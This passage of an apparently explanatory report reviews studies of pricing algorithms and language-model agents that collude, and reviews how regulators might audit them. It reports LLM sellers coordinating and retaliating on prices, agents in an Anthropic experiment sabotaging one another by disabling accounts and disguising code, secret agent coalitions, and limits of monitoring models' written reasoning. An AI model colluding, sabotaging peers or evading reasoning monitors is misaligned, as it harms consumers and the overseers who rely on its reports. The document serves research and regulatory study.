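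The effect of the wording carries over to other models better than the price level does. Garra (2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*. P1 again led to higher prices than P2, but only 76 percent of P1 runs ended above the Nash price, and only about 5 percent ended above the monopoly price. Under P2, the average price was below the Nash level.

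Fish and colleagues also repeated the P1 condition in 2026 with a newer model, GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79, an index of 0.70, but the profit index was only 0.43. If both sellers had always charged 1.79, each would have earned about 32.5 per round on the experiment's scale, but the actual average was 27.2. Prices must have varied a lot around the average, so 1.79 isn't very representative of a typical pair.

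### Plans that mention price wars

To find out why the prices were high, Fish and colleagues split GPT-4's written plans into 88,419 sentences. Only 239 mentioned a price war. Of these, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding a price war than to starting one, according to a similarity measure, and P1 sellers wrote about 60 percent of the 221.

The researchers then tested whether sentences in a seller's plans affect its prices. They reset each run to an early round, replaced one seller's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its insights, and let it set a price. On average, the price was 0.039 higher than in the original run, which is about 9 percent of the gap between the Nash and monopoly prices. Sentences about undercutting lowered the price by 0.038. Since the researchers erased the insights in both cases, the erasure alone can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

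So the written plans influence the price. But this evidence is about the seller that holds back, and enforcement also depends on whether its rival would punish a price cut. A seller may avoid cutting its price because it expects a price war that its rival would never start. If both sellers do this, they follow an untested convention, and either could gain by undercutting.

To examine how sellers responded to their rival, Fish and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much a seller's price in one round depended on both sellers' prices in the round before. For every 1.00 that the competitor's previous price was higher, a seller's price was 0.103 higher under P1 and 0.022 higher under P2. They interpreted the positive numbers as consistent with reward and punishment, and the larger number under P1 as a steeper reward-and-punishment scheme.

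These numbers are small, though. According to Tran and Yu, a seller that isn't punishing anyone would ordinarily adjust its price by 0.29 to 0.44 per unit change in its rival's price. The P1 sellers' prices also depended on their own previous prices, with a coefficient of 0.484, so a lasting change by the rival would eventually move them by $0.103/(1-0.484)$, or 0.20 per unit, which is still below that range. The regression doesn't show a harsh response to price cuts, but it averages over mostly routine price changes and could miss a harsh response to a rare, deep cut.

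Tran and Yu also ran the same procedure with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, after telling it that only the current round counted. Such a *myopic* seller has no reason to punish anyone, yet the regression gave a coefficient of 0.21, twice the figure for GPT-4 under P1.

Fish and colleagues also tested a version of P2 stating that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. Prices hardly moved, averaging 1.685 instead of 1.689. This result doesn't rule out enforcement, because the prompt didn't specify how strong the preference should be, and a severe threat can deter even quite impatient sellers.

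### Auditing a copied market

Tran and Yu's audit measures the rival's response directly. They copy a running market, including each agent's history and notes, force one agent in the copy to deviate for a single round, and let both versions continue. Suppose both sellers charge 2.00 and the forced price is 1.80. If the rival charges 1.80 in the next round of the copy but 2.00 in the original, it has matched the whole cut, a response of 1.00 per unit of price change. A seller maximizing its current profit would respond by about 0.37 per unit.

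Language models choose their words partly at random, so two copies of a market could come to differ even if no agent deviated. Tran and Yu therefore gave both copies the same *random seeds*, the numbers that determine those choices. When they ran the copies without a deviation, the models on Tran and Yu's own servers gave identical answers in 94 to 98 percent of calls. Models reached through OpenAI's servers did so in only 23 to 45 percent, which makes those results noisier but doesn't bias them.

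They call an outcome enforced if the rival responds to a deviation more aggressively than an ordinary competitor would and the deviation is unprofitable.

*Placebos* are agents that can't collude, such as a trader with no rival or a myopic seller. If a placebo produces the same result as the agents under study, the result isn't evidence of collusion.

*Scale changes* alter the market's units. If all costs and prices are ten times as large, the equilibrium prices are too, and the collusion index stays the same. A seller that always adds 0.50 to its cost has an index of 0.06 in the original units. In the new units, it charges 10.50 when the Nash price is 14.73, and its index falls to −0.94. A large change in the index like this reveals a fixed rule, but a stable index doesn't prove that the agent is behaving strategically.

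The audit also covers a trading market, where the scale change is in *depth*, the amount of random trading by outsiders. Two informed traders learn an asset's value and place orders, and a market maker sets the price from the total. At a depth of 1, each trader orders 0.71 per unit of value in the Nash equilibrium and 0.53 in a cartel, which trades less to keep the price from moving. Equilibrium orders grow in proportion to depth. If both traders instead order a fixed amount $b$ per unit of value at depth $s$, the index is

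$$4\left(1 - \frac{\sqrt{2}\,b}{s}\right)$$

Two traders using Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, behaved nearly the same in two markets, ordering 0.80 at a market depth of 0.5 and 0.93 at a depth of 2. Yet their index rose from −5.1 to 1.4, which made them look fiercely competitive in the first market and more restrained than a cartel in the second.

*Positive controls* are agents that are supposed to punish price cuts, so the audit should detect punishment in them. Qwen3-8B sellers instructed to hold the monopoly price and punish cuts responded by 1.72 per unit, and Q-learners in the test market responded by 1.30. The cut lost money in both cases.

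The Q-learners are a questionable choice of control, because Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that plans longer than a one-round price cut are nearly always profitable against them. Tran and Yu's audit forces deviations of only one round, so "enforced" in their results means that a particular price cut lost money over the next several rounds, not that the agents were in equilibrium.

### What different training partners teach

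Tran and Yu then trained small language models, mostly Qwen3-0.6B, to set prices. Before training, Qwen3-0.6B charged far more than a monopolist would, earned 13 percent of the Nash profit, and did not respond to its rival.

The training method, GRPO, runs eight sessions of 16 rounds in parallel. It credits each price with the profit from that round plus the profit from later rounds, discounted by a factor of 0.9. It then compares this credit with the average for the same round across the eight sessions and makes answers with above-average credit more likely.

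In self-play, the model reached roughly the Nash price within 50 updates, but it hadn't learned to compete flexibly. It set all but 2 of 8,000 test prices at cost plus 0.50, whatever its rival did, and still added 0.50 when the currency changed. A myopic version learned nearly the same markup, so valuing future profit did not explain it.

In the trading market, the agent learned another fixed rule through self-play, which was to order exactly the value shown in the prompt. At a depth of 2, this gave an index of 1.18 and profits 15 percent above the Nash level, about what a cartel would earn. But the agent ordered the same amount in the placebo test, where it had no rival, and its rival never reacted to a forced deviation. Both results suggest a habit that happened to be profitable in this market.

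Next, the model trained against a scripted tit-for-tat seller, which opened at the monopoly price and then copied the model's previous price. The model learned to keep its price near the monopoly level, while a myopic version kept undercutting until it reached the Nash price. So the threat of having its price cuts matched had deterred the model from making them.

Finally, the model trained against a scripted seller that charged the monopoly price but, from the third round on, undercut it by 10 to 25 percent about half the time. The model could deter this cheating for ten rounds by starting a price war, which meant responding with a price at least 0.1 below both the seller's reduced price and the Nash price. The model learned to match the cuts but never learned to start a price war.

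The researchers then paired each trained model with a copy of itself. The table shows the first training run of each kind, with gains measured over nine rounds and in multiples of one round's Nash profit:

| Training partner | Usual price | Profit compared with Nash | Response to a 10% cut, per unit | Gain from the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own copy | 1.50 | 1.05 times | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.00 | 1.50 times | 0.00 | +0.39 |
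| Cheater | 2.00 | 1.49 times | 1.00 | −0.18 |

The last two pairs charged exactly twice their cost in nearly every round, so no analysis of prices or profits could have told them apart. A regression would have had almost no price changes to analyze.

The model trained against a tit-for-tat partner learned not to undercut because its partner would retaliate, but it did not learn to retaliate itself. Its partner never cut prices first, so the model never had to respond to a price cut. Two copies of the model behave as if undercutting would bring retaliation, although neither would retaliate. This happened in all three training runs.

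The cheater-trained model matched price cuts because doing so had been profitable in training. When it played against a copy of itself, the same response made undercutting unprofitable. This enforcement was a by-product, since training had not rewarded the model for deterring anyone. After 50 more updates in self-play, a 10 percent price cut had become slightly profitable, by 0.08.

### How thin the enforcement was

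Only four of the nine cheater-trained models enforced their high price by making a 10 percent cut unprofitable, two of them narrowly. Three others also kept prices high and matched the cut, but the cut was still profitable. In the remaining two cases, prices fell to about cost or below. With so few runs, the true share of such models that enforce a high price could be from 14 to 79 percent.

Matching a rival's last price is a weak deterrent here. At 2.00 each seller earns 0.333 per round. A cut to 1.80 raises the cutter's profit to 0.421, a gain of 0.088. If the cutter returns to 2.00 in the next round just as its rival drops to 1.80, the cutter earns 0.237, a loss of 0.097. Two sellers that copy each other's last price will keep swapping places. With a discount factor of 0.95, each loss slightly outweighs the gain before it, so the cut loses money in the long run. Over the nine rounds of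 the test, however, the cutter has five gains and only four losses, so the cut makes money.

In some of the pairs that failed the test, the price cut alternated between the two agents in roughly this way, so a longer test might have classified those pairs differently. In the four pairs that passed, the rival's price was still lower after eight rounds, by at least three quarters of the size of the cut.

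Small price cuts were profitable even in those pairs. Since 2.00 is above the monopoly price of 1.925, a small cut that the rival matches brings both sellers closer to the price that earns them the most. In general, cuts of up to 5 percent were profitable and cuts of 20 percent lost money. The pairs were therefore not in equilibrium, although the threat of matching made large cuts unprofitable.

Three of nine pairs using other models (larger Qwen3 models or Meta's small Llama-3.2-1B) enforced a high price after training against the same cheater. When Qwen3-0.6B trained with PPO instead of GRPO, all three pairs enforced a high price, though again only barely.

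### Why the price war was almost never tried

If a model otherwise matched every cheat, responding to one early cheat in a session with a price war instead would have raised its later profits by about one round's Nash profit. GRPO would have strongly reinforced that choice, but each of the nine models tried a price war only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 responses to a cheat.

Matching is easier to find by chance because it only requires copying the rival's last price, which appears in the prompt, while a war price does not. Once all eight sessions in a group give the same answers, none is better than average, so the model has nothing to learn from. The training therefore mostly strengthened the model's existing tendencies.

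It's not clear that larger models would have done better. Before training, four larger Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters started a price war in 2 of 31,543 responses to a rival's cheating. Q-learners, which try every price at random, learned to wage the price war in 49 of 50 runs, but they needed about 30 times as much experience as the language models had. With a similar amount of experience, only one in 50 learned it.

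Showing the models a suitable price didn't help either. When Tran and Yu added a reference price of 1.34 to the prompt, most of the trained models opened at 1.34, before any rival had cheated. One model trained with the reference price in its prompt undercut so early that the cheater stopped cheating. That model settled near the Nash price without learning to retaliate.

Forcing price wars during training did teach the model to respond to cheating with them. The researchers replaced one in ten of the model's responses to cheating with a price war and updated the model as if it had chosen the war itself. In all four runs, the model came to answer 30 to 58 percent of cheats with a war of its own. It did not learn to do this when the researchers left the forced wars out of the update. When they forced the war price in rounds without a cheat, the model mostly learned to charge that price unprovoked.

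Yet only one of the four models enforced its high price when paired with a copy of itself. The copies settled at 2.00, a price the cheater had never charged. Two of the models started price wars mainly after a cut from the monopoly price. A third did so mainly in the early rounds of a session, because the prompt showed the round number and training sessions had lasted only 16 rounds. These models had learned to punish in situations that resembled their training, and their partners could usually undercut them safely in other situations.

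Poor exploration kept many Q-learners from discovering that undercutting would pay. Here it kept the models from discovering a punishment that would have paid.

### Models that only follow a prompt

Companies can also use a language model without training it for the market, as Fish's group did. Tran and Yu audited thirteen such models and found little punishment.

None of the traders punished a deviation unless prompted to, and on average they earned no more than the Nash profit. Most models that didn't reason before answering barely adjusted their orders to market depth, which explains why their index could take almost any value.

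Reasoning can also produce a cartel-like outcome by accident. Tran and Yu prove that if a trader expects its rival to order as much as a lone trader would, its best reply is to order half that amount. If both traders make this assumption, together they order exactly what a cartel would, although each has misjudged the other. With three or more traders, the same reasoning would lead them to order nothing. The researchers attribute GPT-5.4-nano's high index when it reasons to a rule about its rival, which may be a similar assumption.

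In the pricing game, six open models had indices from 0.26 to 2.02 under Tran and Yu's own prompt. Multiplying the currency by ten changed the index substantially for most of them, and Qwen3-8B's fell from 1.86 to 0.98. Only Qwen3-32B responded to a price cut more strongly than an ordinary competitor would, but its myopic placebo did too, so the response wasn't evidence of collusion.

GPT-5.2 was the exception. With the prompt and memory files from the earlier GPT-4 experiment, it matched a rival's 10 percent price cut almost exactly, lowering its own price by 1.01 for each unit of the cut, compared with 0.37 for an ordinary competitor. A myopic version did not match the cut. This is the best evidence so far that an off-the-shelf language model will retaliate without being told to.

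The evidence of a working cartel is weaker. Only two of eight sessions reached cartel-like prices, and the average profit was 1.14 times the Nash level, a difference that could be due to chance. Of the other six sessions, one settled above the monopoly price, one ended with sellers at different prices, two settled at low prices, and two still had falling prices when the test ended after 100 rounds. The gain or loss from undercutting was too noisy to tell whether retaliation made it unprofitable. Tran and Yu also couldn't separate the effect of the model from that of the memory files. Giving gpt-oss-20b the same files and a high reasoning setting didn't make it punish undercutting.

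### What the written reasoning can show

GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46 percent of its responses, more than any other pricing model. Some of the open models mentioned them in up to 16 percent of responses, but none of them retaliated. An investigator who relied on such language would have flagged the one model that retaliates, along with several that only mention it. Qwen3-8B traders that could message each other proposed acting together about 80 percent of the time, but they never threatened each other or responded to a deviation.

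In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) compared models' written reasoning with their behavior more systematically, measuring two kinds of agreement between them. Nine models set prices for 300 rounds in markets with two sellers, and eight of them also did so in markets with three.

*Structural faithfulness* is whether a model's stated influences on its price, such as a rival's price, match the patterns in the data. Lee and Park looked for those patterns by testing whether past values of one quantity helped predict another. *Intent faithfulness* is whether a model's prices match its description of itself as cooperating or competing. They counted a price above the rival's last price as cooperative and one below it as competitive.

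Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest profit index, 0.98 with two sellers and 0.36 with three. It wrote openly about cooperating and set prices consistent with what it wrote, but its structural faithfulness with two sellers was the second-lowest of the nine models. GPT-5 had the highest structural faithfulness and earned well above the Nash profit, with a profit index of 0.56 with two sellers and 0.27 with three. Neither experiment showed a reliable relationship between the profit index and structural faithfulness.

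Lee and Park conclude that monitoring a model's reasoning can't serve as a safeguard by itself. This seems right, but their results are somewhat more encouraging than that suggests. The collusive Claude models stated their cooperative intent, and the open models, nearly all of which earned less than the Nash profit, never used cooperative language. A simple search for such language would have been quite informative in these markets, though it might not be if developers trained their models to avoid such wording.

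The measure of structural faithfulness is also less reliable when prices are steady. If two sellers hold the same price for hundreds of rounds, their past prices predict very little, even if either would retaliate at once. This may partly explain Claude's low score, since Claude wrote about watching all its rivals but the data showed few links between their prices.

A model can report its intentions accurately even if it cannot predict how it or its rival would respond to a price cut. Written reasoning can show what an agent expects, but researchers still have to force a price cut to establish enforcement. Lee and Park suggest testing agents with hypothetical moves by their competitors.

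### Anthropic's price coordination and sabotage

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes price coordination and sabotage among the company's Claude models, in separate experiments.

In the pricing experiment, three to eight agents bought a product at the same wholesale price and each tried to maximize its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on explicit minimum prices by the third round. One agent argued in the first round that a price war would destroy everyone's margin. When they could not communicate directly, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board.

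Anthropic attributes this to agents built on the same model acting alike. In another of its experiments, 30 agents started on the same programming project at once, and 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. In another, a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, the agents all chose the same strategy and defected together, which lowered everyone's score.

The evidence from the markets with a private channel supports explicit agreement, which most agents in earlier sections had no means of reaching. It doesn't show what kept the agreement in place. The agents may have been ready to punish a seller that broke it, or they may have followed it because none considered doing otherwise. Anthropic doesn't describe a forced price cut or any response to one.

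The markets without a channel are harder to interpret. Matching a rival's price can enforce a high price, as it did for some of the cheater-trained models, but it can also come from a shared habit. Ordinary competition also leads to identical prices when sellers have the same costs and customers buy from the cheapest, so matching alone isn't evidence of collusion. A shared habit best fits the other experiments, but it is hard to disprove because it would explain both joint defection and joint restraint.

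The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* draws on the same report and argues that current evaluations fail to measure what groups of agents can do or tend to do. In this case, adding a fairly small test would help. After prices had settled, the experimenters could save the market, force one agent to undercut the others in a copy, and see whether that agent ended up worse off.

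The sabotage came from an experiment in which three copies of the same model worked on one piece of software. Each was told to rewrite it in a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. Agents disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and disguised their own code as someone else's. They could harm a rival, but they had no arrangement yet, so they weren't punishing anyone for breaking one.

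Many of these conflicts later ended in truces, including 98 percent of runs with the model Mythos 5. In some runs, one agent had locked the others out and then reversed the lockout, so fear of another lockout could have helped maintain the truce. However, the agents often made peace after realizing that the others were following conflicting instructions, and some then removed their hostile code and asked for a human to decide. In a few Mythos 5 runs, they held a performance contest between the languages, and the losers gave up their assigned task. This behavior looks more like agents changing their goals than like deterrence, though telling the two apart would require forcing a violation of a truce.

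## What can be inferred from market data alone

To test whether agents have learned to cooperate, someone has to make one of them cut its price, and a competition authority seldom has that kind of control. It usually sees only past prices, and perhaps sales. In about 60 percent of the pairs that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained, both prices settled at fixed levels, so an authority would soon see only the same situation repeated. From that, it could learn only one of the 225 entries in each seller's table, and none of those that determine what would happen after a price cut.

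Economists call the situations that arise *on path*. A million rounds of on-path data at 1.775 are no more informative about the cause than a thousand. Eschenbaum and Meylahn therefore propose an audit that queries the programs about situations that never came up.

Prices move more in real markets, but the extra movement is hard to interpret. If a wholesale price falls and one seller cuts its price a day before the other, the second seller's matching cut will look like retaliation. Price wars are ambiguous too. Dou and colleagues' traders started them to enforce cooperation, while Klein's sellers with 25 permitted prices went through similar cycles without being in equilibrium. To tell these cases apart, an analyst would need price changes unrelated to costs, demand or rivals, which sellers rarely make.

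### German petrol stations

The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations. No public record shows which stations adopted pricing software, so Stephanie Assad and three co-authors inferred adoption from detailed price data. They looked for abrupt shifts in how many times a day a station changed its prices, the size of those changes and how quickly it reacted to rivals.

Stations may adopt software because they expect their margins to change, in which case a simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading. The researchers therefore used an *instrumental variable*, something that affects adoption but shouldn't affect margins in any other way. Their instrument was how widely a station's brand had adopted the software elsewhere.

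According to the summary in *Autonomous algorithmic collusion: Economic research and policy implications* (Assad, Calvano and colleagues, 2021), adoption raised margins and prices only at stations that had local competitors. Where there were exactly two stations, margins rose only if both adopted. The original study also found that margins started to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted.

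These comparisons show that the effect must have something to do with competition. If the software had simply been better at working out what drivers would pay, stations without competitors should have gained too. But the cause could still be either learned cooperation or failed learning. Enforcing cooperation requires two sellers that can react to each other, and so do several kinds of learning failure, such as price experiments that happen to coincide. Competing stations might also have bought the same software; Assad, Calvano and colleagues note that at least one company offered its product to several German petrol brands. They also acknowledge that higher margins don't reveal the strategies behind them.

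The delay suggests that the stations' programs learned something, but it doesn't show what they learned. Prices also drifted upwards during training in Asker and colleagues' simulations, where enforcement was impossible. A station that changed its price 20 times a day would make only about 7,300 changes in a year, while Q-learners in the test market need at least 400,000 rounds to settle. If the stations' programs learned to punish, they must have done so in far fewer rounds, or from data pooled across many stations. The delay could also come from managers gradually giving the software more freedom.

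### Online retailers and landlords

Pricing software is even more common online. A European Commission inquiry found in 2017 that most retailers tracked competitors' online prices, and that two thirds of those used software to adjust their own. According to a report that Bichler and colleagues cite, a product's price on Amazon changed every ten minutes on average in 2018.

Some retailers change prices faster than others, and this difference can raise prices by itself. Brown and MacKay, in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, use the difference to explain why online retailers charge different prices for the same product. In their model, the faster firm has lower prices and higher profits.

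Suppose that in the test market a slow seller sets its price first, and a fast seller then charges whatever earns it the most. A slow seller that anticipates this will charge about 1.64, and the fast seller will respond with 1.54. They earn 0.237 and 0.294 per round, both more than the 0.223 each would earn at the Nash price. The average price corresponds to a collusion index of 0.26, although the fast seller never punishes and the slow seller hasn't made a mistake. Price differences between retailers therefore can't show whether their programs learned to collude.

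The US rental housing market has a similar problem. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* cites a 2024 study of this market by Calder-Wang and Kim as part of the growing evidence that pricing algorithms raise prices in practice. It then uses their model of rental demand to test its own explanation, that sellers estimate demand with the wrong model. A third possible explanation is shared information. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) recounts the US Justice Department's allegation that RealPage's software let landlords share confidential data and align their rents.

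### Measuring missed profit

Market data can sometimes show whether a seller passed up profit, even though they can't show how a rival would have reacted to a different price. Regret measures this missed profit, usually by comparing the seller's actual profit with what the best single price would have earned against the same rival prices.

In an invented example, a hotel's only competitor always charges 150. The hotel's profit depends on its own price and on whether the night is busy:

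| Hotel's price | Profit on a busy night | Profit on a quiet night |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 6 | 0 |
| 140 | 8 | 1 |
| 90 | 5 | 4 |

Over five busy and five quiet nights, the hotel charges 150 when it is busy and 90 when it is quiet, for a total profit of 50. The most it could have earned with a single price is 45, by charging either 140 or 90 every night. Its regret is therefore $(45-50)/10$, or −0.5 per night, so by this measure it has missed no profit.

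Yet on every busy night the hotel matched its competitor's high price when undercutting would have paid. *Calibrated regret*, also called swap regret, detects this. It lets the seller replace each price it used with a different one, wherever that price occurred. If the hotel had charged 140 every time it charged 150, it would have earned 10 more, so its calibrated regret is 1 per night. In general, over $T$ rounds,

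$$\text{calibrated regret} = \max_{\sigma} \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[u_t(\sigma(p_t)) - u_t(p_t)\right]$$

where $p_t$ is the price the seller charged in round $t$, $u_t(p)$ is what a price $p$ would have earned in that round, and $\sigma$ is a rule that assigns a replacement to each price.

The stricter measure is necessary because sellers often know things about demand that a regulator doesn't. This knowledge can raise a seller's profit enough to hide what it loses by not competing, as it did for the hotel. Hartline, Wang and Zhang show that the usual measure can fail even when sellers have no special knowledge. In their example, one seller manipulates another that uses a common type of learning algorithm. Prices stay above the equilibrium level for a substantial share of rounds and both sellers benefit, yet both sellers' regret shrinks to zero by the usual measure.

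### Auditing a seller's regret

Jason Hartline and two co-authors turned calibrated regret into an audit in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*. The seller's program must record, for every round, its probability of charging each price, the price it then drew at random, and the resulting sales. The auditor doesn't need the source code or any data from rivals, but does need the probabilities, which aren't part of ordinary market data.

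Next, the auditor estimates how much the program would have sold at other prices. Suppose it charges 1.60 in a random 2 percent of rounds and sells 0.589 units each time. The auditor divides the sales in each of those rounds by 0.02, the probability of that price, to get about 29.4, and enters 0 for all other rounds. The average over all rounds is 0.589, the sales the program could have expected if it had always charged 1.60 against the same rival prices.

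To calculate the seller's calibrated regret, the auditor needs these estimates and the seller's unit cost, which the auditor may not know. The auditor therefore calculates regret for every cost in a plausible range, takes the lowest value, and adds a margin of error, which is larger if the program rarely tried some prices. The seller passes if the total is no more than twice a target level.

A pass means that, for at least one plausible cost, the seller charged close to its most profitable price in each round, given the information revealed by its own choices. If all sellers have almost no calibrated regret, prices end up at the competitive level. A seller can fail because its regret is high or because its program explored too little for the auditor to tell whether its regret is low.

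The amount of data required could be a serious obstacle. Suppose there are five permitted prices, the program charges each at least 1 percent of the time, and the target is 5 percent of the highest price. At 95 percent confidence, the paper's formula then requires about 1.4 billion rounds. Such guarantees are usually very cautious, so a practical test might need far fewer rounds, though probably still many.

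The 2025 refinement makes the audit easier to pass honestly, because a seller no longer has to try every price. For each untried price, the auditor assumes the sales that would make the seller look worst while still fitting the data. If sales never rise with price, for example, the seller would not have sold more at an untried price than at a lower price it did try. If the program changes its behavior slowly, the auditor can also replace the recorded probabilities with the share of rounds in which the seller charged each price, which is closer to the data regulators already have.

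A weakness of this refinement is that the result depends on which costs the auditor considers plausible. When Hartline, Wang and Zhang audited Q-learners with high prices, they found high regret if they allowed only a narrow range of costs, but low regret if the range extended far above the true cost. In the test market, a seller with a unit cost of about 1.35 would do best to charge 1.775 against a rival that also charges 1.775. A seller charging that price with a true cost of 1 would therefore pass if the auditor considered 1.35 plausible.

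### Which causes the audit can separate

Suppose the auditor knows the true cost. A seller that stays at 1.775 to avoid a price war has a regret of 0.031 per round, which is what it would gain from the best one-round price cut. A seller that stays there because it never learned to undercut has the same regret, so both fail the audit. The two sellers in separate towns pass because each was already charging close to its best price. The audit can therefore distinguish a lack of competition from a lack of conflict, but not enforced cooperation from failed learning.

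The audit is deliberately designed to catch both learned cooperation and failed learning. In Hartline's 2026 survey, *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms*, high prices come from programs that learn tit-for-tat or from statistical mistakes, and a regulator may want to exclude both. Hartline and co-authors think it is fair to expect sellers to use algorithms that avoid regret, since these already exist. This is a reasonable standard for pricing software, but failing the audit is not evidence that a seller threatened anyone.

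The audit's records contain more information than the regret calculation uses. Because the program chooses its prices partly at random, some of its price cuts have nothing to do with costs or demand. An auditor with both sellers' records could check whether the rival's price fell more after these random cuts than ordinary competition would explain. This check would resemble the forced price cut but use cuts that occurred without intervention, and it would also miss the effects of longer deviations.

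*Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), an audit for teams of language-model agents, defines regret differently, as how far the result of a joint task falls short of the best the whole team could have achieved. The audit was meant to detect a *coalition*, two or more agents that secretly pursue a goal of their own at the team's expense. Two sellers charging the monopoly price have high regret in Hartline's sense, but they would have none in this sense if the team's goal were their joint profit.

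Some models colluded without further training, especially when they had a secret channel. But Nakamura and colleagues also found "collusion on paper", where agents planned to collude in their messages and then took actions that hardly affected the joint task. Measuring regret helps because it reflects what agents did, not what they wrote. It can't show intent by itself, because a team that is bad at its task also falls short of the best result.

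### High prices without threats or mistakes

A seller can also have high regret while earning as much as it could. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) studies two sellers of identical products that cost nothing to make. Customers will pay up to 1 and buy from the cheaper seller, so competition should push the price to nearly 0.

One seller uses a learning algorithm that guarantees almost no calibrated regret. The other ignores its rival and draws its price from the same probability distribution in every round. This second seller earns the most by charging the top price of 1 about 37 percent of the time and spreading the rest over prices between 0.37 and 1. For any price $p$ in that range, the chance that the second seller charges at least $p$ is about $0.37/p$.

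The learner therefore earns about $p \times 0.37/p = 0.37$ per round whichever of these prices it charges. A tiny adjustment to the rival's probabilities makes a price just below 1 the most profitable, so the learner settles there. It makes a sale whenever the rival charges 1, and the rival undercuts it in the remaining rounds.

| | Learning seller | Seller that ignores its rival |
|---|---|---|
| Typical price | Just below 1 | 1 in 37% of rounds, otherwise lower |
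| Profit per round | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Calibrated regret | About 0 | About 0.63 |
| Gain from switching to another algorithm | About 0 | About 0 |

Customers pay 0.74 on average, about three quarters of the monopoly price. This isn't enforced cooperation, because the second seller never reacts and so can't threaten anyone. If the second seller began to undercut the learner in every round, the learner would lower its price too, but only because a lower price had become more profitable, as any ordinary competitor would.

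The high prices are not a learning failure either. The second seller has a regret of 0.63 because it would have earned almost 1 per round by always charging slightly less than the learner, if the learner's prices had stayed the same. But the learner would have lowered its prices in response. Neither seller could earn noticeably more by changing its strategy while the other kept its algorithm, so the best-response gain is about zero for both and the two algorithms are in a Nash equilibrium. Prices stay high because each seller has committed to an algorithm and the other has adapted to it.

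The second seller's exact probabilities hardly matter. If it picked every price between 0 and 1 equally often, the learner's best price would be 0.50, and customers would pay about 0.375 on average. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that prices stay well above the competitive level whenever the second seller earns at least as much as it would from random pricing. However, their proof guarantees that seller only about 1 percent of the monopoly profit. The figure of 0.74 comes from their numerical calculations with up to 200 permitted prices.

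The result also depends on the sellers using different kinds of algorithms. If both used algorithms with almost no calibrated regret, prices would fall to the competitive level. Auditing both sellers would therefore prevent the high prices, but auditing only the learner would not, because the learner passes the audit while benefiting from those prices.

Researchers disagree about how to interpret this, as Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* reports. Hartline doesn't consider it collusion, because collusion requires two parties. He would allow only algorithms without calibrated regret. Aaron Roth, one of the paper's authors, points out that a seller can have regret by being "kind of dumb". In the equilibrium above, though, the seller with regret isn't making a mistake. A failed audit can therefore result from a threat, a learning failure or a sound business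 decision.

### Equilibria that learners can't reach

Instead of measuring regret, one could calculate how competing sellers should behave and compare this with the market data. A theoretical result in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, July 2026) complicates this approach. The paper studies equilibria in which no player earns more than it could with one fixed action, a class that includes all Nash equilibria. A computer that knows the whole game can quickly find an equilibrium in this class, but in some games, players that learn without calibrated regret never get close to one. The proof assumes that these players' opponents learn gradually, as many standard algorithms do.

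A simplified version of the proof uses a player with three actions and an environment that changes once:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds 1–50 | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| Rounds 51–100 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

To avoid calibrated regret at every point, the player has to choose action 1 in the first 50 rounds, which earns it 25. After the change, it can keep choosing action 1 for at most 25 more rounds, because beyond that it would have done better by replacing action 1 with action 3 throughout. It also can't choose action 3 after the change, because action 2 would have earned more. It must therefore choose action 2 at least 25 times, and it earns at least 25 in total, while the best single action would have earned 0.

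A learning player can earn more than any fixed action would because it adapts its choices to what is happening around it. When its environment is another learner, the two players' actions become profitably correlated, even if they never communicate and both are trying to compete. Correlated prices are therefore not evidence of collusion, and an auditor that required complete independence would fail algorithms that compete properly. An auditor could also calculate a Nash equilibrium correctly but wrongly suspect sellers that didn't reach it.

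Hartline and colleagues conclude that auditors should look at outcomes, for example by running statistical tests on data from actual use. They concede that the games in their proof may not resemble typical markets. In the standard models of price competition that Bichler and colleagues studied, a large class of learning algorithms provably ends up at or close to the Nash price, which is therefore still a sensible benchmark there.

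## Why the cause matters for remedies, law and oversight

Suppose a regulator orders two sellers that use pricing programs to hide their recent prices from each other. If the threat of retaliation was keeping prices high, the order should help, because a program can't punish a price cut it can't detect. If neither program ever learned that undercutting is profitable, the order will probably do nothing. The programs in Asker and colleagues' study had no memory of past prices, yet they still reached a median price of 8.34 in a market where competition would have produced about 2.

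### Remedies that suit one cause

The best remedy for those sellers was letting them learn from prices they hadn't charged. This worked less well on programs with memory and patience, because better information about undercutting doesn't help much if undercutting really does lose money. Those programs' prices stayed above the Nash level partly because they behaved in a way that resembled a trigger strategy.

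More exploration usually lowers prices too, but it could backfire. Tran and Yu's Q-learners almost never learned to punish a cheating rival when they had little experience, but nearly always did when they had 30 times as much. A regulator that made programs explore more might therefore fix a learning failure but produce cooperation enforced by punishment.

Giving an agent a new partner disrupts any arrangement that depends on a particular pair. But Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners recovered most of their lost profit after only about 40,000 rounds with a new partner, or 11 hours if prices changed every second. Nobody can reassign competitors in an ordinary market, so this remedy is mainly useful to a company that runs all the agents. It also fails if the new partner behaves the same way as the old one.

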